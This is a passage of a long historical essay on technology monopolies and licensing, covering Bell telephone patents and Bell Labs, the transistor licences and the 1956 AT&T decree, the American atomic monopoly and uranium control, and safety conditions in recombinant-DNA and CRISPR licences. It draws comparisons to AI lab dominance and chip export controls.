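| 1884 | 148,000 | 33% |
| 1888 | 195,000 | 7% |
| 1892 | 261,000 | 8% |
| 1900 | 1.36 million | 23% |
| 1904 | 3.35 million | 25% |
| 1908 | 6.48 million | 18% |
| 1912 | 8.95 million | 8% |

The number of telephones grew fast in the early 1880s, when hardly anyone had one. Growth then slowed for about a decade and picked up again after the patents ended, even though the United States was in a depression for much of the 1890s. This is better evidence that a patent slowed growth than the record of steam power, which grew about as fast before Watt's patent expired as after. Better equipment may also explain some of the faster growth in telephones.

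Much of the growth came from new independent companies. By the end of 1902 they had 1.05 million telephones and Bell had 1.32 million. The independents mostly set up in places Bell had neglected, but 451 of the 1,002 larger towns and cities with telephones that year had service from two or more companies.

Bell's average revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907. AT&T argued in 1909 that competition had not caused the drop, because revenue per telephone had fallen just as much in cities where it had no competitor. Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* points out that this comparison seems to cover only cities that already had telephones in 1894, so it leaves out places that got their first telephones because of independent companies. Gabel asks why AT&T had not found similar savings during the patent years. AT&T may also have cut prices in some cities to keep competitors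 out.

Bell's patents almost certainly slowed the spread of telephones, but whether they slowed invention is less clear. Gabel reports that before 1907 Bell did little fundamental research and put its effort into buying other people's patents. An undertaker invented the automatic switch, which Bell's leaders resisted and independent manufacturers produced. Michael Pupin, a Columbia University professor, developed the loading coil, which made long-distance calls practical.

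### Control without the patents

In 1907 bankers took over the Bell System and made Theodore Vail its president. Bell had been trying to outbuild the independents, but Vail preferred to absorb them. Bell connected few independents to its lines until about 1913, so in many towns a customer who wanted to reach everybody had to pay for two telephones.

David Gabel (1994), in *Competition in a Network Industry*, concludes that AT&T regained its dominance through predatory responses to new companies. This worked because regulations and trouble raising money kept its challengers from entering every market at once. Sterling, Bernt and Weiss date the end of local competition to about 1921, when Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, making it easier for telephone companies to merge. The independents' share of American telephones eventually fell to about 15 percent.

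This second monopoly had no expiry date. A telephone network becomes more valuable to each customer as more people join, so a large one is hard to challenge. Growth in the number of telephones slowed to 8 percent a year after 1908, though this may have been due as much to how many people already had one as to Vail's purchases.

### A laboratory paid for by telephone bills

Galambos, in *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation in the Modern Bell System*, credits Vail with turning AT&T towards long-term innovation. The company's reasons were partly defensive. In 1927 J. E. Otterson of AT&T wrote that it should keep doing research in the "no man's land" between its business and neighbouring industries, so that it would always have patents to trade with companies that might otherwise enter the telephone business.

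Bell Labs, the research company that AT&T set up in 1925, went well beyond this. Its first head of research listed magnetism, acoustics, physiology, psychology and meteorology among its subjects, because nobody knew which science would help the telephone. Its staff developed radio astronomy, information theory (the mathematics of sending messages), the solar cell and the laser. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that Bell Labs had 6,000 employees in 1950. A third were scientists and engineers, about 1 percent of all those in the country.

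AT&T could afford this because it had almost no competitors and because of how the government regulated it. After 1934, regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its capital. Customers therefore paid for the research through their telephone bills, and AT&T had little to gain by cutting the research. The laboratory grew to 15,000 people by 1965.

A federal investigation in 1934 found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents but actively used only 4,225. Watzinger and his co-authors attribute the unused patents to the breadth of Bell's research. Otterson's memo suggests another explanation, since a patent can be useful for bargaining even if its owner never makes the product.

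In at least one case, AT&T stopped a promising project because it threatened the business. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a magnetic recorder. According to Gizmodo, AT&T ordered the laboratory to end all research on magnetic storage soon after he demonstrated the device. Few people knew about his work until the historian Mark Clark found his notebook in the company's archives some sixty years later. Clark wrote that AT&T also "actively discouraged its development and use by others". Managers feared that people would use the telephone much less if they knew their calls could be recorded, according to a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *The very knowledge that it was possible to record a conversation* (2010).

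The post also points out that the secrecy lasted much longer than any delay to the technology. German engineers developed magnetic tape in the meantime, Americans imported it, and magnetic answering machines were on sale in the United States by 1953. AT&T was not the only obstacle. Clark (1993) blamed social and economic factors for the slow growth of magnetic recording in America. Livingston (1998), in *100 Years of Magnetic Memories*, adds that the science was poorly understood at first and that uses were slow to emerge. AT&T probably delayed the technology at home, but as with the French dyes, work continued in a country outside the monopolist's control.

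Bell Labs offers some support for the hope that a leading AI lab with no close rivals would spend more on safety. AT&T's secure revenue paid for long-term research, some of which had no obvious use to a telephone company. But AT&T's managers chose what to fund, and they were willing to suppress work that might hurt the business. An AI monopolist could likewise fund years of safety research and still suppress a finding that its main product was dangerous. Outsiders might not even know about the finding, as happened with Hickman's recorder. AT&T's worry about recorded calls wasn't absurd, and many customers may have shared it, but the company made the decision for them.

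### The transistor licences of 1952

John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley made the first working transistor at Bell Labs in 1947. A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current. Vacuum tubes could already do this, but they were much larger and often burned out. The transistor made hearing aids and radios smaller and later made modern computers possible, so it is a clear example of a general-purpose technology.

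AT&T controlled the transistor patents but soon licensed them widely. In January 1949 the government had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The suit accused the Bell System of monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices for the transistor. Some of Bell's engineers also wanted outsiders to improve the transistor so that Bell could learn from them.

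In April 1952 Bell held a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them, attended by more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. Over 30 companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance towards later royalties. Bell also published the course material, which engineers came to call "Ma Bell's cookbook". Sony, then a struggling young company in Japan, took a licence in 1953. By 1957 it had a pocket transistor radio on the market, which sold more than 1.5 million units.

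To measure the effect, Nagler and his colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited 72 Bell patents from the group that developed the transistor. They compared the Bell patents with others from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before 1952. Citations to the two sets had followed similar trends until then. The licensing raised citations to Bell's patents by about 135 percent relative to the comparison set. About 44 percent of the increase came from patents in other technology classes, as one would expect if a general-purpose technology was spreading.

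Companies that had attended Bell's courses increased their follow-on work the most relative to their usual patenting, but companies that had not attended produced most of the total increase. The licences therefore seem to have helped even without the course, although their effects are hard to separate. Citations did not rise further when royalties fell to zero in 1956, so access to the licences apparently mattered more than their price.

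A fair comparison for an invention as important as the transistor is hard to find, because engineers might have rushed to build on it in the 1950s whatever Bell did. The researchers therefore also compared citations to the same Bell patents from different fields. As they expected, the licences had little effect in telecommunications, where Bell still kept competitors out of the market, and a larger one elsewhere. They could not tell whether the licences produced extra inventions or only made them happen sooner, though either would speed up a race.

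If the 135 percent figure is right, keeping the transistor closed would have prevented or delayed more than half of the follow-on inventions in those years. This supports the idea that exclusive control of a general-purpose technology can hold a field back. But AT&T gave up this control voluntarily, mainly because it feared losing something worth more. It did so even though the armed forces were interested in the transistor from the start. Its first course, in 1951, was for people working on military uses.

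### The settlement of 1956

The antitrust case ended well for AT&T. In 1917 the US government had pushed the owner of the Wright patent into sharing it because the government needed aircraft. But in the 1950s the Defense Department protected AT&T because it relied on Bell Labs, which had worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War. The Bell System also ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. The secretary of defense wrote that separating Western Electric from the rest of the Bell System would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it no real harm, and in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents.

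The parties settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court then enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge to any applicant except three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. This compulsory licensing covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but could not refuse to license them.

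*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The 2017 working paper matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949, when the lawsuit began, with about 70,000 others by year of publication, technology class and earlier citations. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, companies other than Bell cited the Bell patents 17 percent more than they would have without the decree, or about 135 times a year per 1,000 patents instead of 115.

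The increase began a year before the decree, probably because AT&T had already made its offer. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, the three companies excluded from the free licences, did not start citing Bell's patents more, so a general boom in Bell's fields probably does not explain the increase.

Young and small firms and individual inventors produced about 70 percent of the increase. They cited Bell's patents 32 percent more than expected, while everyone else's citations rose by about 6 percent, too little to rule out chance. Before the decree, Bell had usually charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in return. Established manufacturers had patents to trade, but new firms had few.

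A 17 percent increase is far smaller than the increase for the transistor. It implies that exclusive control had been holding back about one in seven of the inventions that would otherwise have built on Bell's patents. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion, an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

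Watzinger's team also found that the number of new patents rose by about 25 percent in the narrow fields where Bell had patents, compared with similar fields where it had none. The rise continued after the freed patents expired. But it started in 1953, before AT&T offered to license everything, so some of it may have come from the transistor licences or from growth already under way in those fields.

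AT&T continued its research, spending about the same share of revenue on it as before. It built on its own patents a little less, which offset roughly 30 percent of the gain from other companies, and it moved more of its work into telecommunications, the only business it was still allowed to enter. A company without regulated prices might have cut back more, so this is only weak evidence that compulsory licensing leaves the incentive to invent intact.

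### Why telephone equipment did not improve faster

The lawsuit was about telephone equipment, and 42 percent of the freed patents were in that industry, yet almost all the extra citations came from other industries. The local Bell companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could now use Bell's patents for free, but had hardly anyone to sell to. A witness told Congress that the right to make a product was "rather a useless thing" without a market for it.

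The monopoly over customers is a more likely explanation than a lack of things left to invent in telephones. Watzinger and his colleagues found that Bell itself did not slow down its filing of telephone patents.

Compulsory licensing works best, then, when the patent is the main thing keeping competitors out. Making a leading AI lab license its training methods, for example, would do little for a developer without chips. Where licensing works, it lets more firms build on the technology, which spreads power but is also likely to speed up a race.

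The government sued AT&T again in 1974, on much the same grounds as in 1949. The Defense Department objected again, but this time the Justice Department persisted. The break-up that followed separated the local telephone companies from AT&T. Other equipment makers then gained customers that free access to patents had not brought them.

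## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Nobody could take control of a technology from the US government the way it could from Wright-Martin or AT&T. It was the only government with an atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. To stay ahead, it tried to control both the knowledge and the uranium needed to make a bomb. Many American officials expected the monopoly to last far longer than four years.

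### Keeping the knowledge

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb with British and Canadian help, hid its work even from most of the government. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed in August 1946, made this secrecy permanent. It set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over from the army and gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb. Information about making bombs was "restricted data" unless the commission released it, and anyone who passed it on to harm the country could face the death penalty. The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons, since a patent would have made the details public.

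Some of the knowledge was already public. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government released a general account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, supported its release. He wanted to define what people could discuss in public, and he thought the account would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project were also sending Moscow details that Smyth had left out.

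Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal. Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and that building a bomb also took industrial skill and a lot of money.

Secrecy also kept American officials from knowing how few bombs their own country had. In a war plan written in January 1946, military planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman did not have a clear idea of the number either, and he was visibly shocked when he learned it in 1947.

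### Buying the uranium

Uranium seemed to offer firmer control, since the knowledge was useless without the ore. In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy as much of the world's supply as possible. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes the secret survey that guided the Trust's purchases. The survey's staff read tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries.

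The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which had the richest ore known. The Trust bought 3.44 million pounds of Congolese ore in 1944, and the next year the Belgian government gave it exclusive rights to the mine's output. According to *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, by 1947 Groves had paid $37.5 million into a special account exempt from the usual audits. The museum says the money for the survey and the purchases went through his personal bank account so that Congress would not find out.

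Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told the secretary of war in December that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of uranium output. His figure covered only countries already producing uranium, though some later accounts give it as 97 percent of all known uranium. He wrote that in ten years or more, if cost were no object, countries could also start using large deposits of poor ore. The Trust's countries had only 35 percent of those deposits, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves also wrote that nobody could gain control of all the world's uranium, but he thought the Soviets would probably be unable to use their own ore unless they completely disregarded the cost.

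### Guessing how long it would last

American decisions about diplomacy and defence depended on when the Soviet Union would get a bomb. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collect many of the forecasts of that date. The table adds an early one that Zaidi and Dafoe describe.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
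|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, government science advisers | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably the later date |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| US intelligence | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
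| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| US intelligence | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet test took place five days after the last of these forecasts. Intelligence analysts had studied the question for nearly three years, and their estimates had become more precise but less accurate.

People with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly. Gordin explains that Groves knew how hard the factories had been to build and was one of the few people who knew how much uranium the Trust had bought. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought them just as capable as the Americans. The physicists' predictions were closer to the truth than Groves's, but partly by luck, because the shortages of ore and industrial capacity that he expected were what slowed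 the Soviets most.

Groves had also asked the wrong experts, the industrialists who had built the American plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes these talks. A DuPont official told Groves in May 1945 that Soviet workers had let machinery "pound itself to death". An executive from Union Carbide thought one kind of plant would take the Soviets at least ten years without American knowledge. The industrialists knew their own factories well, but they were estimating how long the Soviets would take to copy the American programme under something like American conditions.

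### What the forecasters missed

The Soviet Union was short of uranium at first. Its known deposits were mostly poor, scattered ores in Central Asia. Mellor (2021) reports in *Soviet uranium boosters* that the country had only 430 tons of ore available in the spring of 1945. Before the war, hardly anyone had a use for uranium, so Soviet scientists struggled to get money to look for it.

The Red Army's advance into central Europe then gave the Soviet Union access to much better deposits in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. According to the Historical Association, Czechoslovakia signed a secret uranium treaty with the Soviet Union on 23 November 1945, ten days before Groves wrote his letter. The Soviet secret police also used prisoners to mine the poor ore in its own territory. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough uranium to supply a large bomb programme.

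Western analysts had good evidence of this but did not believe it. In January 1947 an informant reported that a German chemical works was making 30 tons a month of a purified metal that the Soviets used to process uranium, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury writes that 30 tons a month was enough for the Soviets to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than their known reserves seemed to allow. The analysts trusted the prewar geological surveys over the informant and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. They also assumed that Western restrictions on equipment exports were working.

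The Soviets had other advantages too. Their spies saved them time, though Groves, who knew more than anyone about the spying, seems not to have included it in his estimates. They also recruited German scientists. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, concludes that the Germans sped up the work but that the Soviets could have built a bomb without them. Hiroshima also showed everyone that an atomic bomb would work. The Americans had spent years and a fortune without knowing this, and they could not use the bomb without revealing it.

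Stalin ordered a crash programme that same month. Groves had judged what the Soviet economy could manage in normal circumstances, but Stalin was willing to commit whatever resources the bomb required, even though the country was poor and damaged by war. The American monopoly therefore led the Soviet Union to hurry while the Trust was trying to slow it down.

The Trust may have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two, far less than the ten or fifteen years that Groves's forecast implied, but the length of the delay is uncertain. Mellor says the lack of uranium stalled the Soviet programme for the first few years after the war, and Gordin also thinks the Trust hampered it significantly. The Soviets took four years from Stalin's order to their first test. The Americans had taken three and a half, even though they had no spies' reports and no proof that a bomb was possible. This suggests that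 something held the Soviets back, but war damage could explain part of it.

### Britain builds its own

The monopoly also shut out Britain, an ally that had started the first serious bomb programme, then paused it and sent its experts to join the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to cooperate on atomic development, but they kept the agreement so secret that Truman didn't know about it when he became president, and he ignored it when he found out. The Act of 1946 barred the commission from sharing most of its information with any other country and made no exception for Britain.

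In July 1945 Britain and the United States agreed to send all the Trust's uranium to the United States while the war lasted. The US Department of State's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records that the British members pointed out this would leave their country with no reserve. After the war the two governments agreed to divide the Congolese ore, which gave Britain something to bargain with. In 1948 Britain let the Americans have the whole supply for two years in return for a limited amount of information.

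British scientists had come home knowing much of what they needed to build a bomb. The British government decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. The American cut-off probably made this slower and more expensive, but it also gave Britain another reason to want its own bomb, though British leaders might have wanted one anyway for national standing. The Act made Britain, an ally, repeat work that the United States had already done, and it did not stop Britain from becoming the third nuclear power.

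### The Baruch Plan

The United States used part of its lead to seek an agreement that would have ended the monopoly and prevented an arms race. In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had asked Churchill and Roosevelt to begin talks with the Soviets. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed a direct approach to Moscow, but he explained it so unclearly that some colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

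The first detailed American plan came in March 1946. Advisers including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. They thought that inspectors alone could not catch a country that cheated. Their Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for weapons. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have them all if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its own plants and material in stages.

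Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, and Baruch made it stricter. Under his version, countries that broke the rules were sure to be punished, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto the punishment. He also wanted the agency to begin by surveying Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage.

Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed reversing the order of Baruch's plan. Countries would first give up atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, and only then discuss how to verify compliance. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant they would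 never take effect.

Each government would have taken a serious risk by accepting the other's plan. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, said the Soviets could bargain only with what the Americans did not know, which was how far Soviet research had got and how much uranium the Soviets had. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States gave up any bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviets were not building their own. American leaders also wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, because they were rapidly sending their own soldiers home.

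### Could a better offer have worked?

Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), an essay on a history blog, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed Stimson's approach. In *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation for the failure to reach an agreement, but he also blamed the American government for not dealing directly with the Soviet leaders.

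Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with a better plan and better diplomacy. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. In their view, a deal would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries of equal military strength.

Documents from Stalin's files give the pessimists some support. The historian David Holloway discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. Holloway warns that this apparent concession does not mean Stalin wanted an agreement, since he also had reason to look reasonable while criticising the American plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

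The pessimists have the better case, because Stalin had ordered the bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. An agreement might also have collapsed later. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on controlling uranium mines, but by the 1950s uranium had proved too common for that. It also relied on a method of making reactor fuel unfit for weapons, which never worked as its supporters hoped. But we can't know from the failure of Baruch's plan how Stalin would have answered a better offer in 1945, because the United States never made one.

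Overconfidence made a better offer less likely. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most American policymakers were sure they would keep the monopoly for many years and stay ahead in any race that followed. The United States had much less to lose by making a generous offer in 1946 if Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was right than if the monopoly was going to last until 1965. A country can use a lead to gain time for safety only if its leaders have some idea how long the lead will last, and most American leaders did not.

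### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

Some physicists, including Edward Teller, had long believed the United States could build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The government was in no great hurry to build one while it was the only nuclear power. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. The next month the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a hydrogen bomb. They thought it unnecessary and morally wrong, and they hoped American restraint would set an example. Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviets might build one whatever the United States did. Truman sided with the supporters in January 1950, just over four months after announcing the Soviet test.

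The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design in November 1955. The number of nuclear weapons rose from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a leader takes more care when it is far ahead and less when a rival gets close. American decisions about the hydrogen bomb fit this pattern, since the monopoly seems to have delayed that weapon. Decisions about the atomic bomb fit it less well, because the United States went from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 two years later, while it still had no nuclear rival.

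### Uranium then, AI chips now

The Combined Development Trust is a natural comparison for restrictions on AI chips. In both cases, a few allied countries control an input that a rival needs, and the policy gives the rival's government a strong reason to find its own supply, even at great expense.

Chips should be harder to replace than uranium was. Many countries had uranium in the ground, and the Soviets got it by searching harder, using poor ore and taking over mines in central Europe. Making advanced chips requires machines and skills that only a few firms have. A bomb programme also needs a limited amount of uranium, so the Trust's control mattered much less once the Soviets had enough. But AI developers want several times more compute every year, so a rival with enough chips today may be short again in a year.

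In other ways chips are harder to control. The Trust could buy most of the world's rich ore from one mine and send it to one government customer. Chip companies sell millions of chips to private customers, who can resell them or rent them out across borders. Developers can also find ways to train a model with fewer chips. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI and that its methods are more public than nuclear technology was. They also argue that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A race for AI could therefore last longer, and even a large lead might not settle it, which is a problem for proposals that take the Manhattan Project as a model for AI.

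An analyst today who counts a country's known chips and assumes that its models must be far behind could easily make the same forecasting mistake as the analysts who trusted the geological surveys in 1947.

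## Gene-editing patents used to impose safety conditions

The United States tried to keep other countries from making atomic bombs at all. The owner of a technology can instead let others use it on condition that they take safety precautions. Owners of genetic-engineering patents have tried this since the 1970s.

### The Cohen-Boyer patents

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, published a way to join DNA from different sources and have bacteria copy it. Scientists call the result recombinant DNA. The technique could lead to bacteria that make human insulin, but an altered germ might escape and spread disease. In the mid-1970s, leading researchers agreed to pause some experiments while they worked out safety rules.

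*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned in 1971 to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She dropped the plan after another biologist warned that it might spread a cancer-causing gene. Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, helped Cohen and Boyer copy animal genes in bacteria. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974.

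Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's patent licensing, recalls in the oral history *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* that Berg was very upset about the application, and that safety concerns had made Berg hold back. Nobody knows whether Berg's group would otherwise have succeeded first. But researchers who stop for safety reasons can lose a patent to someone who carries on, so a patent race can discourage caution.

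Cohen did not want a patent at first. Reimers told him that a licence could require companies to follow safety guidelines, which no rule did at the time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976, but they covered only the research it paid for. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that NIH preferred guidelines to regulations partly because guidelines were easier to revise. Congress considered bills that would have applied to everyone, but passed none.

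NIH therefore asked scientists, companies and other agencies whether patents could fill the gap. In *Statement on Patent Policy*, its director, Fredrickson (1978), told a Senate subcommittee he had decided that universities could keep their patents on recombinant DNA, but their licensees would have to meet the containment standards in the guidelines, which were meant to stop altered organisms from escaping. Some of the people NIH consulted called this "at best a make-shift solution", because it is hard to regulate anything through patents. NIH agreed in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) that using patents this way was not an adequate substitute for a law.

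The condition also came too late for the most heated part of the race. Scientists had already cloned the insulin gene when the patent office granted the first Cohen-Boyer patent in December 1980. Yi finds little evidence that patenting made the cloning races safer. In one of them, a San Francisco team broke the federal guidelines while working on insulin. The team already had to follow those guidelines because NIH funded it, so a licence condition would have repeated an existing requirement.

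The licences were a great commercial success. A company paid $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year, plus a royalty of usually 1 percent or less of its sales of finished products. *Lessons from the Commercialization of the Cohen-Boyer Patents* (Feldman, Colaianni and Liu, 2007) reports 468 licensed companies and about $255 million in income, or about 0.7 percent of the roughly $35 billion in product sales. Companies had much less reason to resist Stanford's terms than the Cornish mines had to resist Boulton and Watt's fees.

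Cheap licences suit an owner who wants to set safety conditions, because every company that signs one agrees to those conditions. But like AT&T's transistor licences, they are more likely to speed up a race than to slow it.

### What the CRISPR licences forbid

CRISPR is a newer tool that edits genes inside living cells. In its best-known form, a short piece of RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, which the protein cuts. Scientists can use the cell's repair of the cut to disable a gene or insert a new one. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts linked to Harvard and MIT, holds some of the most important CRISPR patents.

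The Broad uses its licences to forbid certain applications. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes two of the agreements. In 2014 the Broad gave Editas Medicine exclusive rights to develop treatments for people. Editas agreed not to alter human embryos or germ cells, meaning eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. Such changes, known as germline editing, pass to a person's descendants, whereas an edit to blood or skin cells affects only the patient. Editas also agreed not to alter animals in order to sell their organs for transplant into people.

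In 2016 the Broad licensed the seed company Monsanto to use CRISPR in farming, with three bans:

- **Gene drives.** An animal with one copy of a new gene normally passes it to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies the gene onto the matching chromosome as well, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. Scientific American reported that this could spread a gene through an entire population in only a few generations.
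- **Sterile "terminator" seeds.** Farmers could not save seed from their crop and would have to buy more every year.
- **Tobacco products.** The Broad, as a health research centre, did not want to help anyone sell more tobacco.

The bans are fairly narrow. The Broad Institute's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* notes that tobacco plants are also useful in basic research and for making medicines, and the ban does not stop that work.

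Guerrini and her colleagues argue that such "ethical licences" have several advantages over laws and professional guidelines. A patent owner can act alone, without waiting for a consensus, and as the inventor it may see the dangers first. It can fit the terms to each licensee and enforce them in court, whereas most professional guidelines are not legally enforceable. Companies may also be more willing to respect terms they negotiated than rules imposed on them. Guerrini's group sees the licences as a way to hold back the most worrying uses while governments decide what to do, not as a replacement for public rules.

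The Editas licence supports the point about speed, because it banned germline editing about a year before December 2015, when Congress barred American drug regulators from considering trials of edited embryos. After that, though, the licence added little in the United States. It is also hard to tell how much Editas or Monsanto gave up, since they may never have planned to do what they promised not to do.

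### Private rules with an expiry date

The Broad consulted outside experts about its farming licences but made the final choice itself. It says in *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* that it may forbid uses that are "socially irresponsible based on current scientific knowledge and societal consensus". Few people will object to its ban on human germline editing, but its ban on terminator seeds is more debatable because it concerns how seed companies make money from farmers, and many people would want elected politicians to decide that. NIH partly avoided this problem in 1978 by tying its condition to public guidelines, which it could relax for every licensee as scientists learned more about the risks.

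A patent owner also has a financial reason to forbid fewer uses. Guerrini and her colleagues accept that every ban makes a licence less valuable, and that some owners might license widely opposed uses because those uses pay well. The Broad, a non-profit, could probably afford to turn away tobacco companies more easily than a start-up could.

A patent owner can enforce safety conditions only if it finds out what its licensees do. Monsanto could hardly sell millions of sterile seeds unnoticed, but an experiment inside a laboratory is hard for outsiders to detect. So would be the use of a patented method for training AI models. Even if the owner discovers a violation, a court can order the company to stop or to pay, but it can't remove a gene drive that is already spreading among wild insects.

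Many of the people doing the riskiest work never sign a licence. According to the Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems*, universities, other non-profit organisations and government agencies need no written licence for their own research. This is good for science, but much of the work on gene drives takes place at universities, where researchers hope to use them against malaria, so a ban in Monsanto's contract doesn't affect them. Guerrini's team reports that Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, planned to close this gap by enforcing gene-drive patents against academics who did not disclose their plans and the safety issues in advance. His condition would have made researchers more open without stopping their work.

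The bans also end when the patents do. The Broad first applied in December 2012, so its earliest CRISPR patents should expire in about 2033. Guerrini and her colleagues consider this an advantage, because it gives society time to decide without letting a private owner make the rules forever. But the delay helps only if governments use it, since gene drives will be just as dangerous after the patents expire, and nobody will then need the Broad's permission to build one.

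### Several owners

A patent owner can set conditions only if people need its permission, and the ownership of CRISPR is still in dispute. *Patent protection for CRISPR* names three groups with foundational patents on CRISPR-Cas9: Feng Zhang's at the Broad Institute, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier's, and Virginijus Šikšnys's in Lithuania.

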